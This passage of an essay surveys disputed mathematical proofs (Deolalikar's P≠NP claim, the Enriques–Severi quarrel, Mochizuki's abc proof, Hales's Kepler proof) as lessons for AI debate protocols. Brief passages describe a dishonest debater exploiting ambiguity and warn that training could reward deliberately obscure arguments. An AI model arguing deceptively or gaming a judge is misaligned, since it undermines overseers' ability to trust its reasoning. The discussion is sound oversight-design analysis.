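The mathematician Terence Tao then located the error that these tests had revealed, which concerned what counts as a short description. For example, no set of conditions on smaller groups of variables can express the condition that an even number of 1,000 variables equal 1, because any 999 of them can have any values. But if we go through the variables in order and record whether the total so far is odd or even, each condition involves only three values: the old record, the next variable and the new record. The description is therefore simple only if it includes these extra values.

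A polynomial-time procedure gives a simple description only if we include its intermediate values. At best, Deolalikar's evidence about k-SAT showed that no simple description exists without those values. The two halves of his proof were about different properties, so they did not produce the contradiction he needed.

The dishonest debater in the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran used the same kind of ambiguity deliberately when arguing about the iceberg, whereas Deolalikar apparently did not notice the ambiguity in his manuscript. Tao commented on Lipton and Regan's *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (2010) that a precise definition would probably have let Deolalikar find the problem himself. Russell Impagliazzo, another complexity theorist, complained in the comments on Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* (2010) that the manuscript had no clear series of lemmas to test.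 Readers were treating a passage as wrong only if they could find no valid interpretation of it, which made vague writing harder to refute.

Deolalikar never publicly conceded. He took down his drafts and said he had sent a journal a version that fixed every issue. Three years later he had neither published nor retracted it. Specialists had made up their minds long before then. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson reported a clear consensus that the proof was fatally flawed.

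His conclusion may still be true. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. In October, an OpenAI model had refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The model found a method whose running time grows more slowly. This does not show that P = NP, because a function such as 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than every polynomial. The refutation has no practical effect either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

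### Why these errors surfaced quickly

Both claims would have settled famous problems, so able people were willing to drop other work to read them. The number of readers mattered less. Wiles's manuscript had six reviewers, while Lipton's blog was on track to get 30,000 readers in a day. In both cases the important objections came from people who knew the relevant methods well and could state them briefly. Immerman's letter was two pages long, and Williams's test takes a few lines.

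Wiles answered every query until he found one he couldn't answer. Deolalikar answered some objections and avoided others, but readers could check Immerman's and Williams's points without his help. Critics of Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture largely lacked this advantage.

Attention on this scale is rare. Impagliazzo noted that two or three other supposed proofs about P and NP had appeared online that month, and hardly anyone discussed them. Tao thought gathering the discussion in one place had saved time overall, because dozens of experts would otherwise have done the same work privately.

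In 2025 a journal published another supposed proof that P and NP differ, which claimed that SAT requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the proof made an unjustified assumption about all possible methods of solving SAT. Allender also noted on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) that one of Williams's algorithms was already faster than the paper said was possible. The paper had passed peer review even though a rebuttal of an earlier version was online. A debate protocol would at least assign a critic to every claim, whether or not anyone found it exciting.

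The proves-too-much test would also help an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong but cannot find the false step. The debater could show the judge that the same reasoning would prove XORSAT hard, then ask the opponent which step works for k-SAT but fails for XORSAT. If the opponent names one, the judge can examine it. Otherwise, the judge has good reason to reject the argument. But Deolalikar did offer a difference, and specialists had to explain why it was not enough. A judge new to the subject might have accepted his answer. A dishonest debater could also use the test against a sound proof by inventing a false parallel.

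## The quarrel between Enriques and Severi

Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi argued for decades about how to prove a theorem on algebraic surfaces that Henri Poincaré had already proved by a different method in 1910. Both were leading experts with good reason to look for each other's mistakes. They found many, but neither produced the kind of proof they wanted.

Enriques and Severi both belonged to the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied shapes defined by polynomial equations. De Toffoli and Fontanari date the school from 1860 to Severi's death in 1961 (*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, 2023). Its greatest achievement was a classification of algebraic surfaces, which Guido Castelnuovo and Enriques began in the 1890s. Their points have complex coordinates, so the surfaces have four real dimensions and nobody can picture them properly. Castelnuovo still relied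 on geometric intuition, which he described in 1928 as a "tenuous flame that can guide us in the dark forest".

### Moving a curve on a surface

Curves on a surface come in families. The simplest are linear systems, which we get by varying the coefficients of an equation, such as λ and μ in λf + μg = 0. Some surfaces also have families that don't fit into any linear system. For example, we can build a surface by attaching a line to each point of an elliptic curve. The lines form a continuous family, one for each point of the elliptic curve, but we can't produce this family by varying the coefficients of an equation.

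Geometers had two ways of calculating a surface's genus, a number that measures its complexity, and expected both to give the same result. In 1871 Arthur Cayley noticed that the results differ for surfaces like this one. The difference is the surface's irregularity, q, which is 1 here. According to the fundamental theorem that Enriques and Severi wanted to prove, q is also the number of independent ways to move a curve beyond its linear system.

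They approached it through the completeness theorem, which concerns infinitesimal deformations. If a curve has the equation f = 0 near some point, we can change the equation to f + tf₁ = 0 and ignore t² and all higher powers of t. This describes a direction in which the curve might start to move. According to the theorem, suitable curves can actually move in every such direction.

In other settings a first step may not extend to an actual movement. The surfaces z = 0 and z = y² touch along the x-axis. If a point on the axis moves a distance t in the y direction, it stays on both surfaces as long as we ignore t². But no point off the axis lies on both. Enriques used surfaces that touch along a curve to explain the objection to his first proof.

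### The proofs of 1904 and 1905

Enriques presented that proof in December 1904. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, explains how it worked. To move a curve, Enriques added a second curve that crossed it. If the two curves have equations u = 0 and v = 0 near a crossing, the pair has the equation uv = 0. He then considered nearby curves of the form uv + t(au + bv) = 0, which belong to a linear system he understood. Since

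(u + tb)(v + ta) = uv + t(au + bv) + t²ab

each of these splits into two displaced curves if we ignore t². Enriques showed that he could get every direction he needed in this way, and Mumford judges this part correct. But once t is an actual number, the t² term matters, and the nearby curve may not split at all. Enriques had found the first steps without showing that they led to real movements.

Severi published his own proof in 1905, and it depended on the same kind of assumption. Castelnuovo built on this work almost immediately. He constructed the Picard variety, a space that records the ways of moving a curve beyond its linear system, and used it to prove that four measures of irregularity agree (Kleiman 2014, *The Picard Scheme*).

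Poincaré's proof of 1910–11 avoided infinitesimal curves. He cut the surface into a family of slices, each a curve, and picked a few points on each slice by fixing the values of certain integrals. As the slice varies, these points trace a new curve on the surface. He could choose q of the values freely, and changing them moves the new curve, which gives actual families of curves with the right number of dimensions.

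In 1921 Severi announced that both algebraic proofs, including his own, were faulty. Both relied on an assumption that had been proved only for some systems of curves. He used Poincaré's construction to prove a narrower version of the completeness theorem, which was enough for Castelnuovo's results. The theory was therefore safe, but Enriques and Severi still wanted an algebraic proof that didn't use integrals.

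### Repairs that failed

Enriques tried again in 1936 with two arguments. In one, he proposed that infinitely close curves add and subtract like ordinary ones. Repeating a first-order step would then carry a curve to second order, third order and so on.

His other argument adapted Poincaré's slices. Each slice has an associated space called its Jacobian, a many-dimensional version of the surface of a doughnut. Enriques extended each infinitesimal step by following a straight line across this space, then joined the results from all the slices. He did not show that they joined properly at certain exceptional slices. Beniamino Segre, a former student of Severi, apparently raised this problem, and Mumford does not think Enriques fully answered it.

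Segre and Severi also published proofs, with no more success:

| Year | Author | Fault | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Assumed that first steps lead to real movements | Severi, 1921 |
| 1905 | Severi | Relied on the same kind of assumption | Severi, 1921 |
| 1936 | Enriques | Did not deal with exceptional slices | Apparently Segre, by 1938 |
| 1938 | Segre | Failed because of "unexpected phenomena" | Severi, by 1944 |
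| 1942 | Enriques | Contained an error | Severi, 1942; Enriques agreed by 1945 |
| 1942 | Severi | Contained a "radical error" | Severi, soon afterwards |
| 1958 | Severi | Assumed that an unproved principle always held | Severi, in the same book |

The two proofs of 1942 appeared together in a Swiss journal. Enriques had found Severi's work "obscure to me and therefore dubious", and offered a proof that he thought overcame the difficulty. Severi criticised it and gave another. In a 1945 letter to Segre, Enriques admitted that his 1942 proof was wrong and said that its error had also revealed the one in Severi's. Severi had meanwhile found his own mistake while lecturing, and in 1944 he wrote that the question was back where he had left it in 1921.

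Enriques still believed his argument from infinitely close curves was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete". He died in June 1946. Severi announced another algebraic proof in April 1947, probably the one he published in 1958.

De Toffoli and Fontanari point out that each of these proofs caused only a fairly short disagreement. The controversy lasted because new faulty proofs kept appearing, whereas the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture concerns a single proof. After 1921, critics usually found a fault within a few years, and Severi found several in his own work.

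A judge asked in 1942 to choose between the two new proofs would have been wrong either way. A flaw in Severi's proof did not support Enriques's. The judge could have relied on Poincaré, and ignored both men, to find out whether the theorem was true. The useful verdict was that neither had a proof, which the judge could reach only if the rules allowed both debaters to lose.

### The missing language

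Mumford writes that Enriques had the right ideas about infinitesimal geometry but "no idea at all how to make precise definitions". Alexander Grothendieck supplied the definitions with his theory of schemes. A scheme consists of a shape and the functions on it. Some of these functions may be nilpotent, which means they are not zero but become zero when raised to some power.

The surfaces z = 0 and z = y² show why this helps. Their common points form the x-axis, where y is always zero. But if we treat the intersection as a scheme, y is a nonzero function with y² = 0. This nilpotent function records a possible first-order displacement away from the axis, even though the intersection has no points off the axis.

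Grothendieck replaced the Picard variety with a Picard scheme, which has exactly q independent tangent directions at every point. The Picard variety has the same points but no nilpotent functions, and it may have fewer than q dimensions. Mathematicians could now state the disputed question precisely by asking whether the Picard scheme has any nilpotent functions.

Pierre Cartier had proved that a scheme with a suitable operation of addition has no nilpotents (nonzero functions with some power equal to zero) in characteristic zero. A number system has characteristic zero if adding 1 to itself never gives 0, and characteristic p if adding p ones gives 0, as happens with remainders after division by p. The Picard scheme has such an addition, so it has no nilpotents over the complex numbers, which have characteristic zero. Grothendieck combined Cartier's result with his own work on spaces of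 curves to prove the completeness theorem algebraically in February 1961. David Mumford taught a course based on these ideas at Harvard in 1964, and his 1966 book made the proof widely known.

The new language also made sense of Enriques's idea of adding infinitesimal steps. Take two first-order steps t₁ and t₂, with t₁² = t₂² = 0, and let s = t₁ + t₂. The order of the steps doesn't matter, so a formula for their combined effect needs only s and the product t₁t₂. We also have

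s² = 2t₁t₂ and s³ = 0

We can therefore replace t₁t₂ with s²/2 and write the whole formula in terms of s. Since s² is not zero, the curve has moved to second order. In the same way, n first-order steps give a movement of order n, but the calculation requires dividing by n!. In characteristic 2, 2 equals 0, so s² = 0 and we cannot recover t₁t₂ from it.

The theorem fails in positive characteristic. In 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa gave an example of a surface with q = 2 whose Picard variety has dimension one, and in 1958 Jean-Pierre Serre gave one with q = 1 whose Picard variety has dimension zero. In both examples, some first-order deformations do not extend to full families.

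An argument that works in every characteristic therefore cannot prove the theorem. Enriques's calculation with u and v is such an argument, because it never divides by anything. Refining that calculation alone could not have completed his 1904 proof. Readers used the same kind of test against Deolalikar's manuscript, but Severi could not have used it in 1921 because nobody had the examples yet. The Italian geometers worked with complex numbers, where division by n! is always possible, and had no reason to notice that their theorem depended on it.

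But these examples do not show that every geometric proof had to fail. Enriques's argument from slices did use the condition the theorem needs, because it relied on straight lines on the Jacobian, which are not available in every direction in positive characteristic. Mumford had once assumed that the Italians were hopelessly stuck, but after studying the 1936 paper he concluded that Enriques had a nearly complete proof that needed modern tools to finish.

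### Why it took until 1961

The best explanation for the lack of an algebraic proof is that the necessary concepts were missing, since people outside the quarrel couldn't find one either. Oscar Zariski, working in the United States, described the faults in the early proofs in a book of the mid-1930s but had no algebraic proof to replace them. Castelnuovo looked for a different route. In November 1947 he wrote to Severi that he hoped to encourage work on the "gap we all perceive" (translated in *Two Letters by Guido Castelnuovo*, Ciliberto and Fontanari 2022). There was no algebraic proof of the results he wanted there until the 1980s, when Pierre Deligne and Luc Illusie found one using methods far beyond his.

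Even without the missing concepts, Severi located the faulty assumption in 1921 and Enriques explained the objection to it. But the repairs were hard to judge, because nobody had exact rules for adding infinitely close curves or joining them across slices. A critic could call a step doubtful but couldn't settle whether it was valid. In the dispute over polyhedra, mathematicians could at least compare rival definitions.

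Reliance on intuition better explains the many faulty proofs. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the school's standards for accepting a proof no longer matched its standards of rigour. Enriques called intuition the aristocratic way of discovery and rigour the plebeian way, according to *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022). In *Francesco Severi* (2018), Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo find that Severi's work became less careful after the First World War, as he grew more confident. But intuition also led Enriques to the idea of higher-order deformations about 25 years before Grothendieck's proof.

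There is less evidence that personal rivalry caused the delay. Severi had been Enriques's assistant in Bologna in 1902–03, and they shared a French prize in 1907 before their friendship turned into open conflict. The conflict gave them a reason to check each other's work, and their exchange in 1942 helped expose two bad proofs. But the conflict may also have made public correction harder. Enriques admitted his own error in a private letter, and he complained that he was not allowed to add anything to his 1942 paper, although Severi was allowed to add a note.

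Severi's power may have protected his mistakes in Italy. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that he used his position to publish and teach doubtful results as if he had proved them. Severi was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and from 1939 he was president for life of the national institute for advanced mathematics. Goodstein and Babbitt (2012), in *A Fresh Look at Francesco Severi*, describe his eagerness to serve the Fascist regime. Enriques came from a Jewish family, as MacTutor's *Abramo Giulio Umberto Federigo Enriques* records, and the racial laws of 1938 excluded Jews from Italian universities.

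He had much less authority abroad. When he spoke at the international congress in Amsterdam in 1954, André Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted him so often that he could not finish. Mathematicians outside Italy were free to reject his proofs and publish better ones, but none of them had an algebraic proof before 1961 either.

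## Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. He has defended the same proof ever since, whereas Enriques and Severi kept replacing proofs that each came to see were faulty. Since 2018, Mochizuki and his critics have known which step they disagree about.

### Sums with few prime factors

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, and let c be their sum. The radical, written r here, is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once.

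| Sum a + b = c | Different primes | Radical r | Power of r that equals c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 11 = 15 | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 330 | 0.47 |
| 5 + 27 = 32 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.02 |
| 3 + 125 = 128 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 2, 3, 23, 109 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

The radical is usually much larger than c, as in the first row. It is smaller only when the numbers contain high powers of primes. In the last row, 6,436,341 is 3¹⁰ × 109 and 6,436,343 is 23⁵.

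According to the conjecture, for every ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums satisfy

c > r^(1+ε)

So only finitely many sums could have a power above 1.01 in the last column. The ε is necessary because infinitely many sums have c larger than r. In 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on, c is a power of 9, so b is divisible by 8. Since r counts the prime 2 only once, b contributes at most b/4 to r, and c contributes only a factor of 3. So r is at most 3b/4, which is less than three-quarters of c.

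The conjecture would have many consequences, including a large part of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles proved. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and the numbers have no common factor, the radical r is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Since c is zⁿ, c is greater than r^(n/3). The abc conjecture therefore allows only finitely many such solutions across all n ≥ 4 combined.

The conjecture allows any finite number of exceptions, so no single sum could refute it. Mochizuki's critics therefore have to examine his argument, whereas Abel's readers could check his series at a few points.

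### From four papers to a journal

In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers on his website, about 500 pages in all. They set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and rely on more than a dozen of his earlier papers. Much of that earlier work is in anabelian geometry, which studies how far the symmetries attached to a system of equations determine the equations.

Three months later the mathbabe blogger Cathy O'Neil objected to reports that Mochizuki had settled the conjecture. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) wrote that an argument counts as a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians. She held that convincing them was Mochizuki's responsibility and that they had no duty to work out his argument for themselves.

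In 2015 Oxford University hosted a workshop where many specialists in neighbouring fields read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who took an early interest in IUT, recalls in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that participants learned a lot but the workshop led to no breakthrough.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. That September, Scholze and Stix published a report describing a flaw in the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), Stix called it a "serious, unfixable gap." Mochizuki replied that the proof had no flaw and that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood it.

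In 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that their institute's journal would publish the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor, although he took no part in the decision. The blog post *Latest on abc* calls it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintain that it is flawed. Scholze said his judgement had "not changed in any way". The papers appeared in 2021, but the journal's acceptance did not end the dispute.

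### The disputed step

The dispute is about how Corollary 3.12 of the third paper follows from Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki's method attaches an elliptic curve to a sum a + b = c, much as Wiles studied a curve attached to Fermat's equation. The curve's height roughly measures how many digits the numbers have. A suitable upper limit on the height in terms of the radical would prove the conjecture.

Mochizuki (2026) explains the strategy with a simpler example in *On the Formalization of IUT*. He takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each x in the right-hand copy with its Nth power in the left-hand copy. If N is 2, then 2 matches 4, 3 matches 9, 5 matches 25, and 6 matches 36. The matching preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 9 = 36, but not addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 9 is 13, not 25.

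In this example the height of x is log x. Moving from right to left multiplies the height by N, because log(xᴺ) = N log x. Mochizuki wants to describe both copies, including their addition, to within a small error, using only what they have in common. He admits that this looks hopeless for ordinary whole numbers.

Taking Nth powers can respect addition if we ignore enough detail. Suppose N is 3 and we record only remainders after division by 3. Then (2 + 5)³ = 343 and 2³ + 5³ = 133 both leave remainder 1. Cubing now respects addition, but only three different numbers remain, so we can no longer measure size. IUT has to ignore enough detail for the two copies to agree while keeping the information about height.

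In outline, Theorem 3.11 describes a construction that gives a range of possible values for the height after the power map. If the original height is h and the error is at most E, the range runs from Nh − E to Nh + E. The argument for Corollary 3.12 then treats the original height h as one of the values in this range. If that is correct,

Nh − E ≤ h, and therefore h ≤ E/(N − 1)

For example, with N = 10 and E = 90, the height h could be at most 10. But if h is not in the range, the calculation places no limit on it. In the full theory, the error depends on the radical, which is how the radical enters the final inequality.

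### Two copies or one

Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating its many copies of the same objects as one. Heights are real numbers, and comparing two means putting them on the same number line. If both copies use the same scale, the example gives h = Nh, which is false unless h is 0. If we divide every height in the left-hand copy by N, it gives h = h, which is true but useless.

Allowing an error does not help if the error must cover the whole mismatch. It then has to be at least (N − 1)h, and the inequality becomes

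Nh ≤ h + (N − 1)h

This holds for every h, so it sets no upper limit on h. Scholze and Stix concluded that the same thing happens in IUT, where any correction large enough to make the copies agree makes the inequality trivial.

Mochizuki replies that their simplification removes what the theory needs. When the two copies are labelled, matching x with its square means only that 3 on the right corresponds to 9 on the left. Removing the labels turns this into x = x², which is false for 3. He agrees that working within a single copy leads to the mismatch, but denies that his proof works within one.

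In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) complains that Scholze and Stix never proved any logical connection between their simplified theory and his. They wrote only that they were confident that restoring the details would not change their conclusion. He also says they have not published their report in a peer-reviewed journal, and that they refused his many offers of further discussion.

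Mochizuki has a point about the missing connection, because a contradiction in a simplified theory refutes the original only if the simplification is faithful. But showing that one criticism fails does not justify the step, and he still has to explain why h belongs in the range.

### Joshi's position

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, rejects both accounts. Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) says that Mochizuki was right to suspect that a theory of this kind exists but did not prove that it does, and that his methods from anabelian geometry are not strong enough to prove it.

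The missing pieces include a proper definition of "arithmetic holomorphic structures", according to *Controversial math proof divides experts in bitter academic dispute*, an article on Earth.com. These structures are supposed to distinguish the copies that Scholze and Stix treat as the same. Joshi says that he has supplied what was missing, that Scholze and Stix's criticism is mathematically false, and that the abc conjecture is proved once his work is included.

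Mochizuki has not welcomed the help. His 2025 report dismisses a series of preprints, apparently Joshi's, without naming their author, and compares them to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot. He argues that their author has published nothing in either of the two relevant fields.

| Who | Does the Scholze–Stix criticism refute the proof? | Does the published argument prove Corollary 3.12? |
|---|---|---|
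| Scholze and Stix | Yes | No |
| Mochizuki | No | Yes |
| Joshi | No | No, but he says his additions complete it |
| Project LANA | Not by itself | Undecided |

Joshi's position is a problem for a protocol with two debaters. If he is correct, Scholze and Stix were right to reject the published proof, but their reason was wrong. The judge would then have to reward either Scholze and Stix's false criticism or Mochizuki's incomplete proof.

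### Lean as the judge

Mochizuki and another group, Project LANA, have turned to Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki called a formal version of IUT an important goal. By April 2026, he was describing Lean mainly as a way to communicate. He thinks the logic of the disputed step is simple and that he lacks a way to get people to look at it properly.

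Mochizuki describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not spend years on his papers unless they already have some confidence in the theory, but can gain that confidence only by studying the papers in detail. When he tells them that the logic is elementary, they take it as an insult or refuse to believe that such simple reasoning could prove the abc conjecture, whereas a program would do neither.

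To make the step easier to explain, Mochizuki split it in two. He introduced an intermediate statement, "3.11.5", which does not appear in the published papers, and his group wrote outline code for the argument from there to Corollary 3.12. He reported that this had conveyed the logic to arithmetic geometers who knew Lean well. But he thought the code was still too bare to release, and his group had not finished the part leading to 3.11.5. Even if Lean accepts the second half, critics can still ask whether Mochizuki has proved all of its assumptions.

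Project LANA began as an undisclosed attempt to check the theory from outside. Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University, a Japanese online university, started preparing it in autumn 2023 and announced it in March 2026. The other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had already led the team that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean.

The group was well suited to the task. Topaz works on both anabelian geometry and formal proof, and Hoshi, a member of Mochizuki's institute, was responsible for explaining IUT to the others. The group spent more than a year on it, with intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. In ZEN University's March announcement, Topaz said that they kept reaching the same point from different directions. They could now state it precisely enough for Lean but could not get past it. Hoshi said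 that many members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he blamed his own explanations.

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project's interim report published on 17 July, names two things that many members could not follow. Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why two ways of calculating the size of the original quantity are "tautologically equivalent". They also do not explain how one of several possible outputs of the construction can be identified with the data determined by its input. In the simple example, this is close to asking why h is in the range.

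Project LANA (2026) describes the obstacle as a compatibility problem at the final stage of the argument. The group suspended judgement on whether this was a real gap or a limit of its own understanding.

The report partly agrees with Scholze and Stix. A commenter quoted its discussion of their criticism under Woit (2026), *Various and Sundry*, a post by the Columbia University blogger Peter Woit. The group agrees that Scholze and Stix's version of the comparison fails, and that the correction needed to repair it is too large to prove the abc conjecture. But the group reads Mochizuki as comparing quantities within one copy instead of between two. On this reading, the proof depends on a compatibility condition that the group cannot prove but describes as "not manifestly false".

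Kedlaya had already concluded that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication. Woit, who calls his own opinion non-expert, thinks these distinctions change little. Scholze and Stix said in 2018 that Mochizuki could not justify this step, and eight years later nobody else can justify it to a willing team. Woit concludes that the journal published a proof with a gap. He also says that Scholze and Stix never claimed to have proved the gap unfixable, though his description is more cautious than the phrase Stix used in 2018.

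Woit is right that the published argument has a gap where a justification is missing. The group spent more than a year on it, with a patient expert to explain the theory and every reason to want a positive result, so they are much less likely to have missed something than a reader who gives up after a week. Whether somebody can fill the gap is a separate question, and the group's caution about it is still reasonable.

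### A proof by another route

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with extensive help from the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he released only the statements of the results, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where each proof should be. He released 41 files, according to Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026).

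Alpöge said the proofs would follow soon. Less than three weeks earlier, he had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, and the teams behind Lean and its library had certified it the next day. The number theorist Daniel Litt expected proofs of the new results to appear shortly, but on 8 December nobody outside the project could check them.

A complete proof by someone else would establish the conjecture but would not show whether Mochizuki had proved it. Like Kempe's, his argument could fail even though its conclusion is true. A disproof would show that his argument fails, since no valid argument proves a false statement.

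To test Mochizuki's argument in Lean, somebody has to formalise his own derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. A Lean proof that the theorem implies the corollary would not settle the matter by itself, because in ordinary logic any statement implies a true one. If somebody proved the corollary by a different method, Lean would accept the implication even if the proof never used Theorem 3.11.

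Fewer people may want to check the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof once they have another proof of abc. Mathematicians stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem long before anybody located the error, and the same could happen here. People might still want to use IUT's methods on other problems, and they would need to know whether the step works.

### The burden of explanation

A mathematician with a sound but difficult proof and one who could not see his own mistake would both tell a critic, "You have not understood my proof." A judge who cannot follow the mathematics may turn to the debaters' credentials instead, but they don't help much here. In a discussion under the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit answered the suggestion that Scholze knew too little anabelian geometry by pointing out that Stix is an expert in it.

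O'Neil puts the burden of explanation on the author, while Mochizuki puts much of it on his critics. Mochizuki cites the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only if they believe they can supply full details promptly. He applies this to people who say that IUT contains a contradiction, but it applies equally to anyone who announces a proof of the abc conjecture.

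The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A critic who says that a step cannot work must show why, so Mochizuki can fairly ask Scholze and Stix to show that their simplified theory matches his. Saying only that he has not justified the step requires much less argument, because he is the one claiming to have a proof. Project LANA disputes Scholze and Stix's claim that the step cannot work, but its experience supports the weaker criticism.

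The rules of Barnes and colleagues put the burden on the critic, so Mochizuki could have won under them by showing that Scholze and Stix had refuted the wrong theory. Putting the whole burden on the author creates the opposite problem, since a dishonest critic could reject every explanation and never lose.

A better rule would let the critic ask the author to break a disputed step into smaller ones. The critic would then have to choose one of these to dispute, and the author would have to break that one down too. An author who just repeated that the step was obvious would lose the point, as Alice would if she refused to say how many primes lie in each half of her range. Limiting the number of requests would stop the critic from stalling, provided the author could, within that limit, reach steps that the judge could check.

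Under this rule, Mochizuki would not, for now, count as having proved the conjecture, and whether his theory can be repaired would remain open. The rule would sometimes reject a sound proof because its author needed more time to explain a new theory, but the author could return with a better explanation. Accepting arguments that nobody can follow would be worse in AI training. If a debater could win by saying that its critics had failed to understand, training would reward arguments that are hard to understand.

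Mochizuki says that quite a few mathematicians understand IUT, so a judge could also ask several of them to write out the disputed step separately, the way Barnes and colleagues proposed questioning separate copies of a debater. If their versions conflicted, they would not share a settled argument. Even if the versions agreed, each mathematician would still have to explain why h is in the range, since people who learned the theory from the same teacher could all repeat the same unexplained sentence.

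## Proofs too long for their referees

Mochizuki and his critics at least know which step they disagree about. Two other proofs, one about packing balls and one about classifying symmetries, had so many steps that no referee could check them all. Mathematicians had to decide how far to trust the parts nobody had checked.

### Kepler's conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges. We can describe that arrangement by dividing space into cubes and putting a ball at every corner and at the centre of every face. Eight cubes share each corner ball and two share each face ball, so each cube has 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls. The balls touch along the diagonals of the faces. In a cube of side 1 the diagonal is √2, which is four radii, so the balls fill

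4 × (4/3)π(√2/4)³ = π/√18 ≈ 74.05%

of the space.

A proof must show that no arrangement of balls, even an irregular one, fills more than 74.05% of space. Each ball has a region of space that is nearer to it than to any other ball. Some balls fill more than 74.05% of their regions, so the proof can't treat each region separately. If twelve balls touch a central one at evenly spaced points, the central ball's region is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so there must be looser regions nearby. The proof has to show that the looser regions always offset the tighter ones.

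Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a proof in 1990 and published it in 1993. He planned to average the density over each ball and its neighbours. Gábor Fejes Tóth, a Hungarian specialist, reviewed the paper and found that many of its key statements had no acceptable proof. In 1994 Thomas Hales published a detailed criticism in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*. One of the main complaints was that Hsiang had assumed certain arrangements were the worst cases without proving it. Hsiang defended his proof in the same magazine the following year.

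The two men still disagreed after the exchange, but most specialists sided with Hales and still regard Hsiang's proof as incomplete. Much like a debater, Hales knew the subject well and had something to gain if Hsiang was wrong, because he was working on a proof of his own. Like Katz questioning Wiles, he had no counterexample and objected that Hsiang had not justified his steps.

### Ninety-nine per cent certain

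Hales completed his own proof in 1998 with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. In the 1950s László Fejes Tóth, Gábor's father, had suggested that the problem could be reduced to a finite calculation, though one far too large to do by hand. For his version, Hales had to eliminate about 5,000 possible arrangements of neighbouring balls.

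To eliminate an arrangement, the computer replaced the exact geometric conditions with simpler, looser ones that any real packing would also satisfy. If the looser conditions ruled out a density above Kepler's, no real packing of that kind could exceed it. Otherwise, Hales had to divide the case into smaller ones and try again. The whole process required solving roughly 100,000 optimisation problems.

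The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after about four years, he reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

The 99% figure was the referees' confidence in the whole proof, and they could not have calculated it from the parts they had checked. A debate judge would readily have accepted the proof on that basis. But Hales wanted certainty, and in 2003 he started a project to produce a formal proof. In 2010 he and five colleagues published a reorganised version of the original argument, along with a list of errors in the original. The team finished the formal proof in August 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the work at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

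The formal proof showed that the referees were right to believe the theorem. We cannot tell from one case whether referees who say they are 99% certain are right 99% of the time.

### Classifying finite simple groups

The second proof is about groups, which describe symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can be on top in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 24, and every rotation can be undone. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group.

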